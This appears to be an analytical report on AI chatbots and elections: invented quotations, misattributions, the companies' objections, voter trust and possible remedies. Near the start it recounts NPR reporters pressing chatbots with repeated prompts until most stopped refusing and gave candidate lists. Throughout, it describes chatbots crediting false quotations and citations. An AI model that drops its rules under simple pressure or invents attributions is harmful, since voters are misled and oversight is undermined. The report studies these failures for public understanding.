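NPR had more success when it pressed chatbots to recommend candidates. According to Bot Mutiny, NPR's reporters tested five chatbots on New York races while posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter. All five declined at first. The reporters then pressed them, for example by saying they were "in a hurry", and after two or three prompts Meta AI, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT each gave candidate lists to the liberal and the conservative, but not to the independent. Gemini declined throughout, so the pressure worked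 in 8 of the 15 combinations of chatbot and voter.

The two results are compatible because the tests had different aims. The Brennan Center's researchers tried to get chatbots to accept false claims, while NPR tried to get them to break a rule against giving a certain kind of advice. That advice, such as a list of candidates who match a voter's views, can be entirely accurate. NPR's test therefore shows that chatbots can quickly stop refusing, but not that they then made anything up.

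IFPG's researchers also asked "attack questions", which were about criticisms that candidates' opponents had made. The chatbots generally drew on less trustworthy sources to answer them. This seems a likely way for a false quotation to enter an answer about a candidate, but Bot Mutiny's summary gives no count of false attributions in these answers.

### The companies' objections

Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, which developers use to send requests to a model from their own software. A company's consumer app may add instructions, search tools and safeguards that the API lacks. The ten-state study's researchers acknowledge the same weakness for five of the six models they tested.

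A model's election answers can differ greatly between its API and its browser chatbot. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, tested chatbots before German state elections in 2024. Through the API, 45% of Gemini's answers were inaccurate before the votes in Thuringia and Saxony, and 60% before the vote in Brandenburg. In a web browser, the Gemini chatbot blocked election questions very effectively, so a voter who used it would have received few of those wrong answers.

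The objection explains less about the 2026 results. IFPG told NPR that it had found Claude's API and web answers comparable, though only in an internal comparison. De la Fuente and colleagues tested Muse Spark by typing the questions into Meta's own chatbot, because Meta offered no comparable API. Muse Spark had the lowest English accuracy of the six. They caution that its results are not directly comparable with the others, but a consumer app doesn't guarantee accurate answers. States United also found errors in consumer products in 2025.

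Claude also made more errors than ChatGPT in three tests with different questions. In Forum AI's test, its rate of factual errors was 41%, against 9% for ChatGPT. In the ten-state study, 36% of its English answers were inaccurate or incomplete, against 11%, and in IFPG's test its error rate was about one in three, against one in ten. Such a consistent gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Testing through an API could still have exaggerated it if the tests left out a safeguard that matters more for Claude, and only a direct comparison with the consumer app can settle that.

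Companies have also changed their products since some of the tests. An October 20 update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works was now available in ChatGPT throughout the US. The ten-state study took place four months earlier, so it can't measure the effect of that change. Anthropic announced a similar partnership. Schaul and Duncan write that these efforts did not prevent significant errors in the Post's test, but they don't say whether each guide came before or after the new information was available.

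In response to the Post's questions, Amazon paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides, and OpenAI appeared to change how ChatGPT responds to requests for them. Such fixes make a published error rate out of date, but they don't show that the chatbots became more accurate on untested questions.

OpenAI objected that NPR's experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. This is a good reason not to treat 8 out of 15 as a rate for ordinary users. But NPR was testing whether the chatbots would keep refusing, and deliberate pressure is a reasonable way to find out. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center argued that a rule against recommending candidates has to work every time.

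Anthropic said that Claude's two lists only responded to the criteria in NPR's prompts. That distinction is fair if the voter asked which candidates share a particular view, but someone who wanted to know whom to vote for might not notice it. The company also reported that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in a sample from late September. That figure does not cover questions about voting rules or about what a candidate said.

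Anthropic said in response to Forum AI's study that it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data. The request is reasonable, especially for the misattributed quotations, because a reviewer checking that count would need each quotation, the person the chatbot named and the source Forum AI used to identify the real speaker. De la Fuente and colleagues offer their full set of answers and grades to researchers on request, so researchers can at least check how they classified each error.

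## What invented attributions mean for voters

An invented attribution can affect an election only if a voter asks a chatbot a question, gets a false answer, believes it, and acts on it or passes it on. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, often using questions unrelated to elections. They know a fair amount about who uses chatbots and whether people check sources, but very little about what people do afterwards.

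### Who asks

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. Of all adults surveyed, 49% used chatbots, 42% used them to search for information, and 13% used them to get news. More people (60%) read the AI summaries at the top of search results. These figures cover every subject, so they don't show how many people asked about elections.

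*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May 2026 survey by the polling firm Change Research, in which 15% of voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, while 68% were likely to learn about candidates from news articles. Change Research recruited its 1,892 respondents through online ads and text messages, so the sample may lean towards people who are comfortable with digital tools.

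Nobody knows how many of these voters receive an invented attribution. Forum AI's rough count suggests only that a few percent of chatbots' news answers credit a quotation to the wrong person.

### Whether people believe it

A false source can make an answer more convincing. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions about topics such as gun control, immigration and inflation. Only some participants saw reference links with the answers. The links made people trust the answers more and feel more willing to share them, and invented or broken links had as much effect as valid ones.

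The researchers changed the links but did not add errors to the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a fake link makes people believe a false statement. Links clearly raised trust on three of the nine questions, but not on those about gun control, immigration or taxes.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that even randomly chosen citations raised trust. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the bad citations, but people who already had doubts may also have been more likely to check.

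*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that six models told to cite their sources included at least one link in 85% to 98% of answers. How often a model cited sources was a poor predictor of its accuracy.

#### Few people open the cited page

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references and hovered over about 22%, the highest rates among the nine. The percentages are rough with only 12 students, but even people told to judge accuracy opened few of the sources.

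A larger experiment found more checking. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the participants, 82 visited at least one page that was not an AI tool on every question, and 63 did so on none. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to check. The experiment probably encouraged checking, because it put a web search button below the chatbot and participants knew the extension was tracking them.

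Only 1% of the non-AI pages participants visited were links the chatbot had supplied. Those who checked nearly always ran their own search instead, and those who visited more non-AI pages were no more accurate. Opening the cited page can show that a quotation doesn't appear there, while a general search may find only that the candidate holds similar views, which makes the invented quotation seem more plausible.

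#### Whether the words sound right

Voters may not be able to tell from a quotation's wording that the politician never said it. For *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* while impersonating the real panellists, half of whom were politicians. They then asked 948 people in Britain to rate the real and imitation answers.

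When participants saw one answer at a time, they rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers by 0.66 standard deviations, a medium-sized difference. When they saw both together, the gap shrank to 0.22. Participants judged that about half of the imitations differed in content from the real answer, but these judgments had little to do with how authentic the imitations seemed. An imitation could therefore sound like a politician while expressing a view different from the politician's own.

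The comparison favoured ChatGPT because the real answers were transcripts of people speaking live on television. Newer models would probably imitate politicians at least as well, but the study isn't evidence of that. The study also tested deliberate imitations of whole answers, whereas a chatbot's accidental invention may be a single sentence.

### Whether anyone acts on it

Javaid (2026), in *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, reports that some voters were asking AI to research their ballots and help them choose candidates. Li and Aral's results suggest that people might also share false answers, but Li and Aral measured only how willing participants said they were to share.

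None of these studies measured votes or turnout, so none shows that an invented attribution changed a vote or kept anyone from voting. Such an effect would be hard to detect, because chatbot conversations are private and a voter who believes a false quotation has no reason to report it. Researchers also could not reasonably test for it by giving real voters false quotations before an election. More broadly, a team at MIT told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for definitive conclusions about chatbots' bias or accuracy.

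### The case for concern

Suppose, for illustration, that a million voters each receive one answer about a candidate and that 1% of the answers contain an invented attribution. Then 10,000 people would see one. If the model makes up new wording each time, each of them could see a different false claim. No single claim would spread widely enough for a fact-checker to find it or for the candidate to deny it.

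A planted falsehood is easier to trace than one a chatbot invents. In August 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". A Russian influence operation had made up the remark, and six of the ten chatbots repeated it as fact, according to The Decoder. Because the claim was circulating publicly, NewsGuard could identify it, debunk it and test chatbots on it.

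Local candidates are probably the most exposed. In a working paper, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful. There may be little published about a candidate for county office, and a few dozen votes can decide the race. If a voter sees a false quotation on the eve of the election, there is almost no time to correct it.

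### The case for reassurance

Voters who don't ask a chatbot may use a worse source. Wack's finding appears in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, an August 2026 report on an experiment with NewsGuard. The researchers wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

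The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They also left a story unchallenged less often than search results did, even though a page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story. The standard for chatbots was lenient too, since an answer that repeated a false story but added a caveat further down did not count as a complete failure.

Meta AI credited a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and did not mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could not find official confirmation. The AI summaries above search results did worse overall than chatbots, and failed to challenge false stories more often than the ordinary links did.

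AI can also help voters resist false claims. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written warnings on 5,432 registered voters just before the 2024 US presidential election. Some voters received warnings about rumours of voter fraud or faulty voter rolls, through either an article or a chatbot conversation. Others received AI-written material on other topics, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read published articles that made the false claims.

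The warnings reduced belief in the rumours, and the effect was still there when the researchers contacted 4,385 voters again after the election. It also extended to rumours the warnings had not covered. The articles worked about as well as the chatbot, but only a tenth of participants were assigned articles, so the comparison could have missed a small difference. The warnings also raised trust in elections, but that effect weakened over time.

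Scattered errors may also have little effect on results. If the 10,000 people in the earlier example were spread evenly across the 435 US House districts, each district would have about 23 of them. If one in twenty changed their vote because of what they read, about one vote per district would change. A hundred times as many answers would change about 115 votes per district, which could decide a very close race, but only if most of the errors favoured the same side.

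Nobody has counted the invented quotations that reach voters, so the case for concern depends on assumed numbers. The evidence for reassurance comes largely from false claims that researchers already knew about, which would not include a new quotation from a chatbot.

### Refusing or answering

One way to avoid false answers is to refuse questions about elections and politics. Chatbots used to refuse more often. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten leading chatbots' responses to false claims in the news in August 2024 and August 2025:

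| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Debunked it (the remainder) | 51% | 65% |
| False share of the questions answered | 26% | 35% |

NewsGuard blames the increase in false answers on web search, which led the chatbots to answer more often but exposed them to unreliable sites. The headline figure covers only false answers, but correct ones also increased. As refusals fell by 31 percentage points, false answers rose by 17 points and debunks by 14.

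Whether voters gained depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. If debunking a false claim scores one point and a false answer loses one, as in the marking scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence threshold of 50%, the chatbots scored 33 in 2024 and 30 in 2025. A heavier penalty would make the older, more cautious chatbots look clearly better. A heavier penalty seems right for made-up quotations, since a voter loses little by not receiving one. But a chatbot that refuses to give a registration deadline could also keep someone from voting if they don't look it up elsewhere.

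The two-year comparison is weak evidence of a trend. According to Euronews (2025), NewsGuard tested only ten false claims, each in a neutral, a leading and a malicious prompt, so a third of the prompts tried to get around the chatbots' safeguards. The results also change a lot from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a false-answer rate of 20% for 11 chatbots, one month before the 35% rate.

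A company can also block answers to only certain questions. After NPR told Microsoft which questions its Bing summaries had failed on, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. This prevents the known errors but not invented quotations that nobody has reported.

### Comparing the remedies

Three other remedies let a chatbot keep answering some election questions. They work against different errors:

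| Remedy | Wrong voting rule | Quotation the model invents | False quotation on a website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer voters to the official election site | Helps | Little help | Little help |
| Quote only retrieved text, with a link | Helps if the source is current | Prevents it | Does not prevent it |
| Say that no source was found | Helps if the model would otherwise guess | Prevents it | Does not prevent it |

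#### Official election sites

Referring voters to the election office works well for questions about deadlines and polling places because the office that publishes the rules usually also administers them. Chatbots do this inconsistently. States United found that Google's AI summaries mentioned a state's official election site in 55.6% of answers, but the lists of links shown in place of summaries never recommended one. ChatGPT's answers about candidates for governor contained an average of 5.6 links to Wikipedia but almost no direct links to state election sites.

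Referring voters to election offices does little to help them check quotations, because those offices generally don't keep records of what candidates have said. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that election tools would ideally use a curated, verified database of political information and policy platforms. Such a database could include candidates' speeches and statements, but somebody would have to keep it complete for thousands of local races. Velez was reluctant to dismiss the existing tools, since most voters won't spend hours in a county clerk's office.

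#### Retrieved quotations

Developers could let a chatbot put words in quotation marks only after ordinary software has found the same words on a retrieved page. This would stop the model from inventing or altering quotations, but it would still let through the remark planted about Grosu, and the chatbot might still credit real words to the wrong speaker.

A link alone is not enough, because few people open one. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), an interview study, showed participants several designs in which clicking a citation opens a panel with excerpts from the cited page. Ouyang and Narechania's students hovered over references more often than they clicked them, so it would probably be better to show the passage and its speaker without requiring a click. The software should copy that passage directly from the page.

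#### "I could not find a source"

When a chatbot can't trace a quotation, it should say that it found no source. It should not claim, as Copilot did to Wiener, that no record exists.

This remedy would also withhold some correct answers, as abstention did in Tran's test of a small model. Warnings can have a similar drawback. Li and Aral found that coloured highlighting of a model's confidence reduced trust even when some of the highlighting marked high confidence.

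A voter can still ask the chatbot to look again. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to review the evidence and sources usually produces a better answer. If the new search still finds no speech or interview containing the quotation, the chatbot should give the same answer, however often the voter asks.
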